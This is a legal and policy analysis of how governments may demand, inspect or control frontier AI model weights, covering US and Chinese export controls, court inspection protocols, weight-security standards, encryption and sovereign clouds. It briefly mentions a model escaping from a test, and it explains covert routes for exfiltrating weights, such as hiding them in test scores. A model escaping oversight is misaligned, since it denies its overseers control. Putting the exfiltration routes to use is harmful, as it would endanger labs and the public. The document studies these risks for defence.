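Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a foreign person is anyone who isn't a US citizen or lawful resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. Foreign governments are also foreign persons.

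Storing well-encrypted technology abroad isn't an export if the owner keeps the keys, except in Russia and countries under a US arms embargo. Lab A's encrypted backups may therefore never have been exported in the legal sense. But giving a foreign official the keys, knowing that the official will use them to read the file, requires the same licence as giving the official the file itself.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export control because they are the technology itself. But the regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and it isn't obvious what that other item is when the technology is a general-purpose model.

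### The 2025 control on weights

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before leaving office. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created the first US export control written for model weights. The control covered models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, unless the developer had published the weights. A lab would have needed a licence to send covered weights almost anywhere, with an exception for companies in some closely allied countries.

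The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, though much commentary has treated it as repealed from the date of the announcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded it on 19 November 2026 and confirmed that nobody had ever enforced it. The new rule also deleted the category for weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes, and did not replace it.

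### The letter of 12 June 2026

The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic by sending an "is informed" letter, not by relying on the 2025 rule. Such a letter requires one company to get a licence for a particular export. It takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

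The letter required an "individually-validated license" before Anthropic exported, re-exported or transferred Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It threatened civil and criminal penalties. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds:

1. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
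2. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

The second ground doesn't fit the letter well. Section 744.22 concerns particular users in particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign national, including Canadians and Anthropic's foreign staff. The first ground is broader, but the Commerce Department had never used it to control access to an AI model. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the letter and that the law didn't require them to.

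The government feared that a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable's safeguards, could help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had found only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The company complied anyway, and disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't sort its users by nationality.

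Experts at the British government's AI Security Institute, who had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, lost access along with everyone else. Under the letter, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let the institute's foreign staff prompt the model again.

On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, the exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The letter didn't mention Fable. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

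No court ruled on any of this. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company whose Canadian employees had used Fable, sued in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled. Legion argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's lawyers. The government withdrew the letter without conceding that it was unlawful, so it could try the same legal theory again.

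Allied governments mostly asked for their access to be restored. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) says that G7 leaders reportedly discussed a trusted-partner channel that would restore access for vetted allies and firms, and that EU officials later repeated the idea. No formal channel is publicly known. Such a channel would have let allies use the models, but getting the weights would have required a much larger concession. Competitors saw an opportunity. Lawfare reports that the Chinese lab Z.ai released downloadable weights the next day, and that Japan's Sakana advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls".

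### Whether using a model remotely is an export

When a foreign official sends a prompt to a model in a US data centre, the weights stay there. In advisory opinions on similar facts in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that using software on a provider's computers isn't an export if the user receives no source code or controlled technology. The opinions were still on the BIS website when the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic.

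The Harvard essay adds two arguments against the department. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology isn't a release, because nothing has been revealed. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it.

The second point matters because the department's best argument is probably that access allows distillation. But if sharing object code isn't a release just because someone could laboriously reverse engineer it, it's hard to see why a chat should be a release because someone could use it for distillation. Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, under which particular answers count as technology if they help someone build a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. That could justify blocking those answers, but it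 would justify a ban on all foreign use only if the lab's filters couldn't stop them.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Supporters were still pressing for it in late June, and it is not publicly known to have become law. The think tank IAPS says in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly, so it might not cover a chatbot even if it passed.

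The bill suggests that BIS lacks this power today, as critics of the June letter argue, but it isn't conclusive, since Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm a power that an agency already has. BIS's new rule from November is stronger evidence. It restricts Chinese companies' remote use of American chips by requiring a licence for the chips when they go to a data centre that will serve those companies, or when a data centre later starts serving them, so BIS didn't need to call the remote use itself an export.

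Whether export controls apply when a foreign government examines a model depends on the form of access. Delivering a copy of controlled weights is an export, re-export or transfer on any reading, but prompting the model probably isn't. The rules are less clear for evaluators who work inside a lab. If they read controlled source code, the lab has released it to them. If they retrain the model on the lab's chips without taking the weights away, the lab can argue that it has released nothing, because even someone who saw the weights on a screen would learn almost nothing from them.

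### What applies in December 2026

With the 2025 category gone and the June letter withdrawn, no public US control is specific to model weights, but the general export rules still apply. A lab needs a licence to send unpublished weights to embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, to most organisations on the Commerce Department's blacklist, and to military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. A model built for a weapon could also fall under the separate rules on arms exports. Published weights are generally outside the regulations.

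Lab A could therefore normally give its Frankfurt copy to a German agency today without a licence, so it couldn't tell a German judge that US export law forbids it to comply with an order to hand over the weights.

That could change before the judge's deadline. BIS could send Lab A an "is informed" letter, and a letter about weights would have a stronger legal basis than the one about access. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control in a temporary category for newly sensitive items, so every lab would at least know the threshold. A lab might challenge either measure under the First Amendment, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

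A lab that doesn't want to hand over its weights has a reason to tell the Commerce Department about the demand, since the department might prohibit the transfer. But a foreign court might treat the lab less favorably if the lab had requested the prohibition.

### China's controls on AI technology

China has restricted exports of the algorithms behind personalised recommendations since 2020, which gave its government a say in any sale of TikTok. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed extending the same system to AI models by adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The consultation closed on 15 November, and no final version is publicly known.

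According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), China's draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive state data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or core government work. Companies could export restricted technologies with a licence. The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain, for example through open-source release.

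Since 16 October, a temporary rule has required companies to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it. The rule also covers deals that were already under way. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October, according to a state-linked account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

China's Ministry of Commerce has been much clearer than the US Commerce Department about remote access. Yicai's *商务部：对于纳入限制类的人工智能技术开展海外本地化部署* (2026) reports a ministry spokesperson as saying that installing a restricted model on computers abroad would be a technology export, but offering it through an API, an app or a website would not. A company that installs the model on its own overseas cloud might get an automatic licence.

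The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves out of China. That would cover a Chinese lab that sent its unpublished weights from Beijing to a German court. It seems to leave a gap for a copy already in Frankfurt, because handing that copy to German officials moves nothing out of China. The US rules on re-exports and in-country transfers are designed to close this gap. China could also close it by attaching conditions to the original licence.

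### A European order for the Frankfurt copy

Suppose the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends Lab A a letter requiring a licence for any transfer of its weights. The European Commission then orders Lab A to deliver the copy of its weights stored in Frankfurt to Brussels for an evaluation under the AI Act. Lab A would first argue that the Act doesn't allow the Commission to demand a copy. If that argument failed, Lab A would need a licence from BIS to comply with the order.

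Delivering the weights to Brussels would be a re-export to a foreign person, so Lab A applies for a licence. BIS normally has up to 90 days to decide. It could approve the transfer, refuse it, or allow the Commission to test the model only on Lab A's machines, so a US agency would be deciding how European officials may enforce European law.

If BIS refuses, Lab A has to choose which law to break.

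| | If Lab A delivers the copy | If Lab A refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can punish it | US authorities | The European Commission |
| Financial penalty | Criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation; civil penalty of about $375,000 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is higher | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Other consequences | Up to 20 years in prison for individuals who break the law wilfully; loss of the right to export | Restriction or withdrawal of the model from the EU market |

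The US civil penalty is hard to predict because it depends on the value of the transfer. Lab A would say that a transfer without payment has no value, while the government could point to what the model cost to build. The European fine could easily be larger, since it rises with the lab's revenue. But Lab A's executives would almost certainly obey BIS, because they live in the United States and the AI Act carries no prison sentences.

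The AI Act has no procedure for weighing a conflicting foreign law, whereas American courts would consider comity. The Commission must still keep its fines proportionate, and Lab A would have a good case for a low fine if it had applied for the licence promptly and offered another way to run the tests. Whether it can offer one depends on the wording of the BIS letter. If the letter covers only the weights, Commission officials can test the model by sending it prompts, but if it resembles the June letter, Lab A would need a licence even for that.

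German prosecutors could avoid part of the problem by seizing the disks themselves, because Lab A would not have transferred anything. Lab A would still need a licence before giving the prosecutors the decryption keys.

In the UAE, the local firm might hand over decrypted weights without asking Lab A. That would be an unlicensed in-country transfer if the BIS letter also bound the firm. US prosecutors would struggle to prosecute a company in Abu Dhabi, but the Commerce Department could cut off its supply of American chips, which a data-centre operator may fear more than prosecution.

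## Answering an order: refusal, inspection or a copy, and the risk to the weights

Companies seldom refuse a lawful order outright. They usually argue about how much to hand over and in what form. For weights, the form matters most, because a state with the right to examine a model may not need its own copy.

### What a company does when an order arrives

A company's lawyers can follow much the same steps whichever state sent the order.

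1. Check the authority. They confirm that the sender is genuine, that the law cited covers this kind of file, and that the order names the company that holds it. In 2021 Apple and Meta gave customers' details to hackers who had sent fake emergency requests while posing as police. A forged order would be a cheap way to try to steal weights.
2. Preserve the files. For logs, this means switching off automatic deletion. For weights, staff can record a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and then leave the file alone. Making a spare copy for safekeeping would only give thieves another target.
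3. Tell the customer, unless the order or the law forbids it.
4. Contest secrecy. A US judge can forbid a provider to mention an SCA order if notice might lead a suspect to flee or destroy evidence, for example. The provider can ask the judge to lift or shorten the ban. Google took one such challenge, over business customers' data, to a federal appeals court on First Amendment grounds, as Chavez recounts.
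5. Narrow the request. OpenAI's policy says that a request must identify the user's account unambiguously. Pfefferkorn asks how the company will apply this to a warrant that starts from a prompt and matches several accounts.
6. Challenge the order or comply. A provider can ask the court to cancel it, occasionally with a motion under section 2703(h).

A company that fails to get a US grand jury subpoena cancelled usually can't appeal straight away. It first has to disobey the subpoena and be held in contempt. It can then appeal the contempt order, often while fines accumulate.

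Preservation can also become a burden. In May 2025 a judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025). The order covered chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally deletes from its systems within 30 days. OpenAI stored them separately and let only a small legal and security team open them. The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the judge signed on 9 October.

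Some business customers had a contract under which OpenAI never stored their prompts or the model's answers. As OpenAI explained at the time, the order didn't affect them because there was nothing to preserve.

### When the cloud company receives the order

The company that receives an order decides how to answer it. If prosecutors serve Lab A's cloud company, that company chooses whether to object, although Lab A owns the weights and has far more to lose. The cloud company faces fines if it refuses and loses little if it complies.

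Lab A's contract can require the cloud company to refer officials to the lab first, to warn the lab whenever the law allows, and to hand over no more than the order demands. But the contract can't override a secrecy order, so Lab A might learn about the demand months after the cloud company has handed over the file.

If Lab A finds out in time, it can ask the court to hear its objections. It may be able to appeal sooner than if it had received the order itself. Under *Perlman v. United States* (1918), the owner of documents held by a third party can sometimes appeal immediately, because the third party is unlikely to risk contempt to protect someone else's files. Most later cases involve privileged documents, so Lab A couldn't count on an immediate appeal for weights.

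Chavez says the largest American cloud companies press governments to approach the customer, and contest orders or narrow them. But Microsoft disclosed in its report for the second half of 2025 that it had handed over a European business customer's content. The five foreign business customers affected a year earlier were all outside the EU.

### Four forms of access

A state can examine a model in several ways, and each reveals something different.

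| Form of access | What the state learns | What can leak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written answers and documents | How the lab says it built and tested the model | Trade secrets in the documents |
| Testing through an interface | How the model responds to the officials' prompts | Enough answers to train an imitation |
| Supervised inspection on the lab's machines | How the model works inside and how it behaves after retraining | Know-how, and possibly small parts of the weights |
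| A full copy | All of this, plus unlimited private use | The whole model |

Written answers are the safest option for the lab but the least reliable for the state, because officials have to trust what the lab tells them. They are often sufficient when the question is about an event, such as a model escaping from a test.

Testing through an interface lets officials check the model's behaviour for themselves, but it can't show them much about why the model behaves as it does. The lab's filters may also hide what the model would do without them, though the lab can switch them off for the officials.

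Officials can answer almost any question about a model's dangers through supervised inspection. They can study the model's internal calculations, or retrain it to see what it does without its safeguards, while the weights stay on the lab's machines. Nobody can memorise a trillion weights, so the main leak is likely to be know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some techniques can escape through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

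A full copy lets a state use the model without the lab, which is its only advantage over a good inspection. If the state doesn't want to do that, inspection should be enough.

### How American courts have organised inspections

The closest precedents are copyright lawsuits in which newspapers and authors asked to examine AI companies' files. In the New York Times case, the court allowed inspection of ChatGPT's source code only in a secure room with no internet connection, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). Sterne Kessler's *Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation* (2025) explains that protocols for inspecting training data mostly copy the rules for source code. OpenAI introduced one of the first such protocols in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* in September 2024.

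Microsoft, a co-defendant in the Times case, held data used in the later stages of training OpenAI's models. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) sets out how the newspapers' lawyers and experts may examine them:

- Microsoft puts the data on a secured laptop in a secure room. Reviewers can't bring in phones, cameras or drives, except to take their notes away under supervision at the end of the day.
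- Microsoft learns each reviewer's name at least five business days before the first visit. Reviewers sign a non-disclosure agreement, show identification and sign a log each day.
- With notice, reviewers can run automated searches around the clock for several days.
- Their notes can record results, such as match scores, but can't copy the data.
- Microsoft can watch for copying, but only from outside the room.
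- Reviewers who want an extract must ask for it. Microsoft has seven business days to deliver it or object, and the court settles any dispute.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulated Source Code Protocol* (2026), from a case against the AI search company Perplexity, adds numerical limits. Besides the lawyers, only six outside experts can see the code. They can normally print up to 500 pages of each version, and no more than 25 in a row.

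These rules would work even better for weights than for code. A few pages of code can contain a lab's best idea, but 500 printed pages hold only about 1.5 megabytes, less than 1/600,000 of a 1-terabyte file of weights.

A court would still have to adapt the rules, because a laptop can't run a frontier model. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes, although NVIDIA tested its version on eight. The lab would therefore have to set aside part of a data centre and disconnect it from other networks. It would also have to vet the reviewers' software, since a program that reports test scores could hide pieces of the weights in the scores. The lab would need to limit how much data leaves the room, as well as what the data is about.

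Inspection on a lab's machines also requires the reviewers to trust the lab. In 2024 the Times accused OpenAI of destroying data on a machine that the newspaper's experts were using. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that the Times only had to repeat its searches. The Perplexity protocol forbids the company to read, alter or delete the reviewers' working files. Prosecutors who suspected a lab of a crime would need at least that much protection, and might reasonably insist on a neutral site.

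The biggest difference is that a judge can punish a newspaper's lawyer who breaks the rules, while a foreign ministry that takes a copy against the rules will probably be immune, and its own courts may approve of the copying. An inspection ordered by a foreign state is therefore much safer for the lab if it happens in a data centre outside that state.

### What happened to the ChatGPT logs

The same lawsuit shows how hard it can be to narrow a demand. The newspapers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million. The newspapers then asked a judge for 120 million before accepting 20 million.

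The two sides then disagreed about what the sample was for. OpenAI thought that they would search it together and that the newspapers would receive only the relevant conversations, but the newspapers wanted all 20 million. In a brief to the court, OpenAI (2025) cited the newspapers' own estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations had any particular relevance to their claims, which would be 200 to 1,200 conversations in the sample. OpenAI suggested finding these by searching for passages from the newspapers' articles, and describing the rest with statistics.

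Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. She reasoned that conversations that copied articles were relevant to the newspapers' claims and the rest to OpenAI's defence. She thought that removing names and other identifying details protected users well enough. OpenAI objected that a conversation about someone's finances or immigration status is still private after the name is removed, which is surely right. But District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports.

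OpenAI complied, with controls meant to stop the newspapers from copying or printing irrelevant chats. In March Judge Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

This was a civil case between companies, so it doesn't bind a court considering a government's demand, but it offers a practical lesson. OpenAI negotiated the size of the sample months before the two sides settled how much of it the newspapers would see, and the judge treated the sample as what OpenAI had to produce. A lab negotiating over weights should agree on the form of access first.

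The judge also pointed to an earlier case in which Anthropic had handed over 5 million conversations. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had volunteered them. One lab's concession can become the standard for others, so a lab that gives a government its weights to avoid a dispute may make it harder for them to refuse.

### What changes when a state has a copy

A second copy of the weights needs its own guards, network and trusted staff. Suppose, using invented numbers, that thieves have a 1% chance of stealing the weights from Lab A in a given year and a 5% chance of stealing them from a ministry. If the two risks are independent, the second copy raises the total chance of theft from 1% to about 6%, and Lab A can't bring it below 5% by improving its own security. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, also points out that thieves can still get a well-defended lab's weights if a less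 secure copy exists elsewhere.

More people would also have access to the weights. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought a lab couldn't secure its weights unless it drastically cut the number of authorised people, perhaps to a few dozen. Others thought this unnecessary or impractical. If a lab did limit access to a few dozen people, adding a ministry's technical team could double that number.

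Some governments would guard the weights better than a lab does. American and British intelligence agencies have decades of experience with secret networks, while the EU's AI Office started enforcing the AI Act with an evaluation unit of 36 people. Even intelligence agencies sometimes fail to keep their secrets, however. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that it had obtained from the US National Security Agency. Attackers soon used one of them in the WannaCry ransomware, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries.

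If the government's copy leaked, whoever obtained it could redistribute the model without its safeguards, as *AI Security Priorities* warns. The lab can ask the government for a certificate of deletion and an audit, but neither would reveal a copy an official had made secretly.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is mildly reassuring about the labs' defences, but it isn't evidence of how well governments would protect weights, because no government is publicly known to have held weights that it compelled a closed lab to hand over.

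### Whether security standards treat a legal order as a threat

Most current work on protecting weights uses the five security levels from RAND's 2024 report, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop most professional but opportunistic attacks. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal staff. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading cyber powers, and level 5 most of their top-priority operations.

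RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could yet achieve security level 5 (SL5). *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains draft requirements, developed with security staff from several labs, that would let labs reach it by 2028 or 2029. The standard would keep weights in "weight enclaves", isolated systems that run only approved code. Each enclave would occupy a single site, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave it. Two people would have to approve any critical operation.

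These standards are about theft. The attacks that Thiergart and colleagues list include disloyal staff, physical intrusion and hacking, but not a court order. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which the company applies to its more dangerous models, is meant to stop criminals, corporate spies, employees and some state-sponsored hackers, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The list does not include a government acting lawfully. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, RAND's categories of attack include extortion and bribery. Those would cover a state that secretly threatened a lab's engineer, but not one that sent the lab a warrant.

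The omission makes sense for a lab's home government, since a company can't promise to keep the weights from its own country's courts. RAND and Thiergart and colleagues both expect that labs may need government help to reach the highest level, so the agencies that help protect the weights could later demand them. Omitting foreign governments leaves a real gap, because a lab could meet every requirement about hackers and still put a server where the local police can order the operator to open it.

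### How long a copy takes

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the time needed to copy it depends only on the speed of the connection.

| Connection speed | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
| --- | --- |
| 10 gigabits a second | About 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | About 22 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | About 93 days |
| 100 kilobits a second | About 2.5 years |

Data centres commonly have connections of 10 gigabits a second or more, so Lab A couldn't reach a lawyer or a judge in the time it takes to copy its weights.

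This is why security researchers want to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold weights. Text takes up so little space that a server answering 1,000 users at once, at 200 characters a second each, sends only about 1.6 megabits a second. At that speed, copying out the weights would take nearly two months. Some experts RAND consulted considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would harm legitimate work.

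A limit on how fast data can be sent out helps against a thief who has to sneak the file out. It does little against an order to Lab A, because the judge can tell the lab to lift the limit or put the file on a drive. It also does little against a data-centre operator who can walk up to the machines.

### Encryption, keys and confidential computing

A cloud company that stores encrypted weights can produce a readable copy only if it holds the key. As part of their "sovereign" products, cloud companies now let customers hold the key.

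The government's next step is to order Lab A to decrypt the file. An American company can't invoke the privilege against self-incrimination, so Lab A would have little ground to refuse if the order were otherwise valid. In Britain, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets authorities demand a key, and refusing can mean two years in prison, or five in national security cases. Customer-held keys therefore rarely defeat an order from a state with power over Lab A, but officials have to deal with the lab directly, so it knows about the demand and can argue against it.

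Lab A could store the key in another country, for instance with a Swiss subsidiary. An American judge would ask whether Lab A could tell the subsidiary to use the key. If so, Lab A still controls the file, and the key's location makes no difference.

Splitting the key gives somewhat more protection. Lab A could divide it among five people in different countries so that any three can rebuild it. Bribing, threatening or arresting one of them would then not be enough to get the key. But if all five work for Lab A, a court can order the company to instruct them to rebuild the key. Splitting it would protect against that order only if at least three of the five were independent of Lab A and free to refuse.

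American courts accept that a company isn't in contempt if it truly can't comply, but generally not if it created the problem to avoid complying. A lab would be in a better position if it had split its encryption key years earlier to stop thieves. Destroying a key after a demand arrives could be obstruction of justice, which carries up to 20 years in prison. RAND's level 5 includes an "irrecoverable key policy", under which nobody can retrieve a key through a backdoor, but that is a precaution to adopt before any dispute.

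Chips normally have to decrypt the weights to run a model, and confidential computing is designed to protect the weights while they are decrypted. The lab releases the decryption key only after verifying that the chip is genuine and running approved software. The weights are then readable inside the protected part of the hardware, but the cloud company's staff and its other software can't see them. With this protection in place, an order to the cloud company would produce very little, even from a server that was answering users.

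Confidential computing isn't finished. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips partly depends on a separate processor, and the makers of such chips don't claim to stop physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several approved operations to extract data. Chavez adds that the technology is less ready for large-scale training than for answering prompts.

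### Lab A's two copies under these protections

Suppose a grand jury suspects Lab A of building its model from a rival's stolen weights and subpoenas the Frankfurt copy. Lab A records the file's hash, prevents changes to the file, and offers a comparison instead of handing over the weights. A neutral expert would load both labs' weights onto an isolated machine, compare them layer by layer, and release only the resulting scores. Two models trained separately from different random starting points have very different weights, while a model adapted from a stolen one usually stays close to the original.

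The prosecutors would have little reason to refuse this. They would get better evidence than from a copy alone, and the rival would also avoid giving its weights to the government. If the prosecutors feared that Lab A might substitute a different file, they could compare its hash with that of the version running for customers.

If the prosecutors secretly serve the order on the cloud company instead, the result depends on who holds the encryption keys. If the cloud company holds them, it can hand over readable weights without Lab A's knowledge. If only Lab A holds them, and the servers that run the model for users use confidential computing, the cloud company can produce only encrypted files. The prosecutors would then have to give up or approach Lab A.

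The UAE copy is much harder to protect because the local firm controls the building. The firm can bypass a speed limit on its own network, and its engineers can bring the tools and take the time needed to attack the chips physically. Cutting off the keys would probably come too late, since copying the weights can take as little as 13 minutes.

Lab A should therefore decide what to keep in the UAE before any order arrives. An encrypted backup with the keys held elsewhere is fairly safe, as long as nobody in the UAE can be pressured into decrypting it. If Lab A wants to serve customers from the site, it could run a smaller model there and answer requests for its best model from another country. Those requests would take a fraction of a second longer, and the UAE government would have no frontier weights to seize.

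## Attempts to put AI systems beyond foreign reach

Governments and cloud companies have devised several arrangements meant to keep data away from foreign states. The most useful test of each is whether it changes whom a foreign state can order to produce the files. Moving a server rarely changes this, but changing who owns the company that runs it, or who can decrypt the files, sometimes does.

Most of these arrangements protect customers, such as a German ministry that uses an American chatbot and doesn't want US agencies to read its logs. Protecting a lab's weights is a different problem, and some of these arrangements make it worse.

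### Local storage and sovereign clouds

Data localisation laws require companies to store certain data inside the country. Local storage alone does not put the data beyond foreign reach, because section 2713 applies to a US provider wherever it keeps the data. Storing the files locally also makes them easier for the host state to seize.

American cloud companies therefore sell "sovereign clouds", which add local staff, local management or encryption to local storage. Chavez describes what the three largest offer in Europe:

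- Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has its own management, separate from Amazon's other regions. EU residents operate it, and Amazon plans to move to EU citizens only.
- Microsoft offers European oversight of its operations and encryption with keys that the customer holds. It has promised to challenge any order to suspend its European services. It also keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if the US government forced it to stop.
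- Google sells software controls on its ordinary cloud, regional clouds that local partners run, and a cloud that the customer can disconnect from the internet entirely.

Amazon runs its version through German companies that it owns. A US court could still order the parent to obtain a file from them, but their German managers would have to hand it over. The parent can normally give those managers instructions, but under German law they don't have to follow illegal ones, so they might refuse if handing over the file would break the GDPR. The court could then fine Amazon in the United States until the file was handed over or the court relented.

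Google's disconnected cloud offers much stronger protection. If the customer runs the machines and Google can't log in, Google has nothing to hand over, and a foreign state has to approach the customer. Customer-held encryption keys similarly protect stored files, but they don't protect data that the provider's software has to read to answer a prompt.

Microsoft acknowledged these limits at a French Senate inquiry into public procurement on 10 June 2025. Senators asked Anton Carniaux, the legal affairs director of Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never share citizens' data entrusted to it by French public bodies with the US government without France's explicit agreement. Carniaux, who was under oath, said that he couldn't, but that it had never happened. He added that Microsoft examines each request and contests those it considers unfounded.

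Carniaux was only describing the law, though many commentators treated his answer as a damaging confession. Microsoft had finished moving European business customers' data to European data centres a few months earlier, but this did not change his answer. His second point was about how often such demands succeed, not whether they can succeed. Later that year, Microsoft handed over content belonging to a European business customer, which may not have been French.

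A sovereign cloud can expose an AI company's model to the customer's government, and the risk grows with the customer's control over the system. Google, for instance, offers its Gemini models on disconnected machines. A ministry that buys this keeps its logs away from American courts, but the model's weights are then in a building that the ministry's own government can enter. Google has to rely on encryption and confidential computing to protect the weights.

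### Local ownership and SecNumCloud

France limits foreign ownership of cloud providers that hold SecNumCloud, a security qualification granted by the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. The qualification lasts three years, with annual audits, according to EconoTimes (2026), which summarises reporting by Reuters. The 2022 version of the rules requires a provider to have its head office in the EU. Non-EU shareholders may each hold no more than 24% of the company, and together no more than 39%. Since 2024, French law has required state bodies that put especially sensitive data in a commercial cloud to choose one with protection against access by non-EU governments.

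A SecNumCloud service can still use American software. S3NS, which the French defence group Thales controls, runs Google's cloud software in French data centres and qualified in December 2025. Google doesn't hold the customers' data, so an order to Google for that data should produce nothing. However, S3NS still needs updates from Google.

A European-owned company that does business in the United States may still have to obey an American court, as the Bank of Nova Scotia did. The US Supreme Court has since narrowed when American courts have authority over foreign companies, so prosecutors would find such an order harder to win today. But OVHcloud, which has services with the SecNumCloud qualification, still faces criminal charges in Canada. A cloud company is best protected from a foreign court if it has no staff, subsidiary or customers in that country, but few large companies would accept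 those restrictions.

### The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a similar system for the whole EU. Its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would set common criteria for four levels of cloud service independence from foreign states, and require member states to decide which public services need which level. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, describes the requirements for each level.

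| Level | Main requirements | Could a US-owned provider qualify? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU. A foreign-owned provider must guarantee that it has no duty to report unexploited security flaws to a foreign government. | Yes |
| 2 | Operating staff in the EU as well, an EU security certificate and a full list of software components. A foreign-owned provider must take measures against foreign access to data and foreign sanctions. | Probably |
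| 3 | EU ownership and control, unless the Commission has recognised the owner's country. | Only if the Commission recognises the United States |
| 4 | EU ownership and control with no exceptions, a "high" security certificate, and effective control over all software components. | No |

Almost every cloud provider that serves the public sector would have to meet level 1. The higher levels would apply where a risk assessment requires them, in areas such as energy, health care, policing and defence.

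Level 1 fails the test because it concerns where things are. Level 2 is ambiguous. It requires a US-owned provider to have legal, technical and organisational measures that prevent foreign access to customers' data, but Carniaux's answer suggests that an honest provider can't promise complete success. If auditors accept reasonable efforts, American companies will qualify while remaining subject to US court orders. Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report written with Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future, expects level 2 to leave room for American companies' sovereign clouds.

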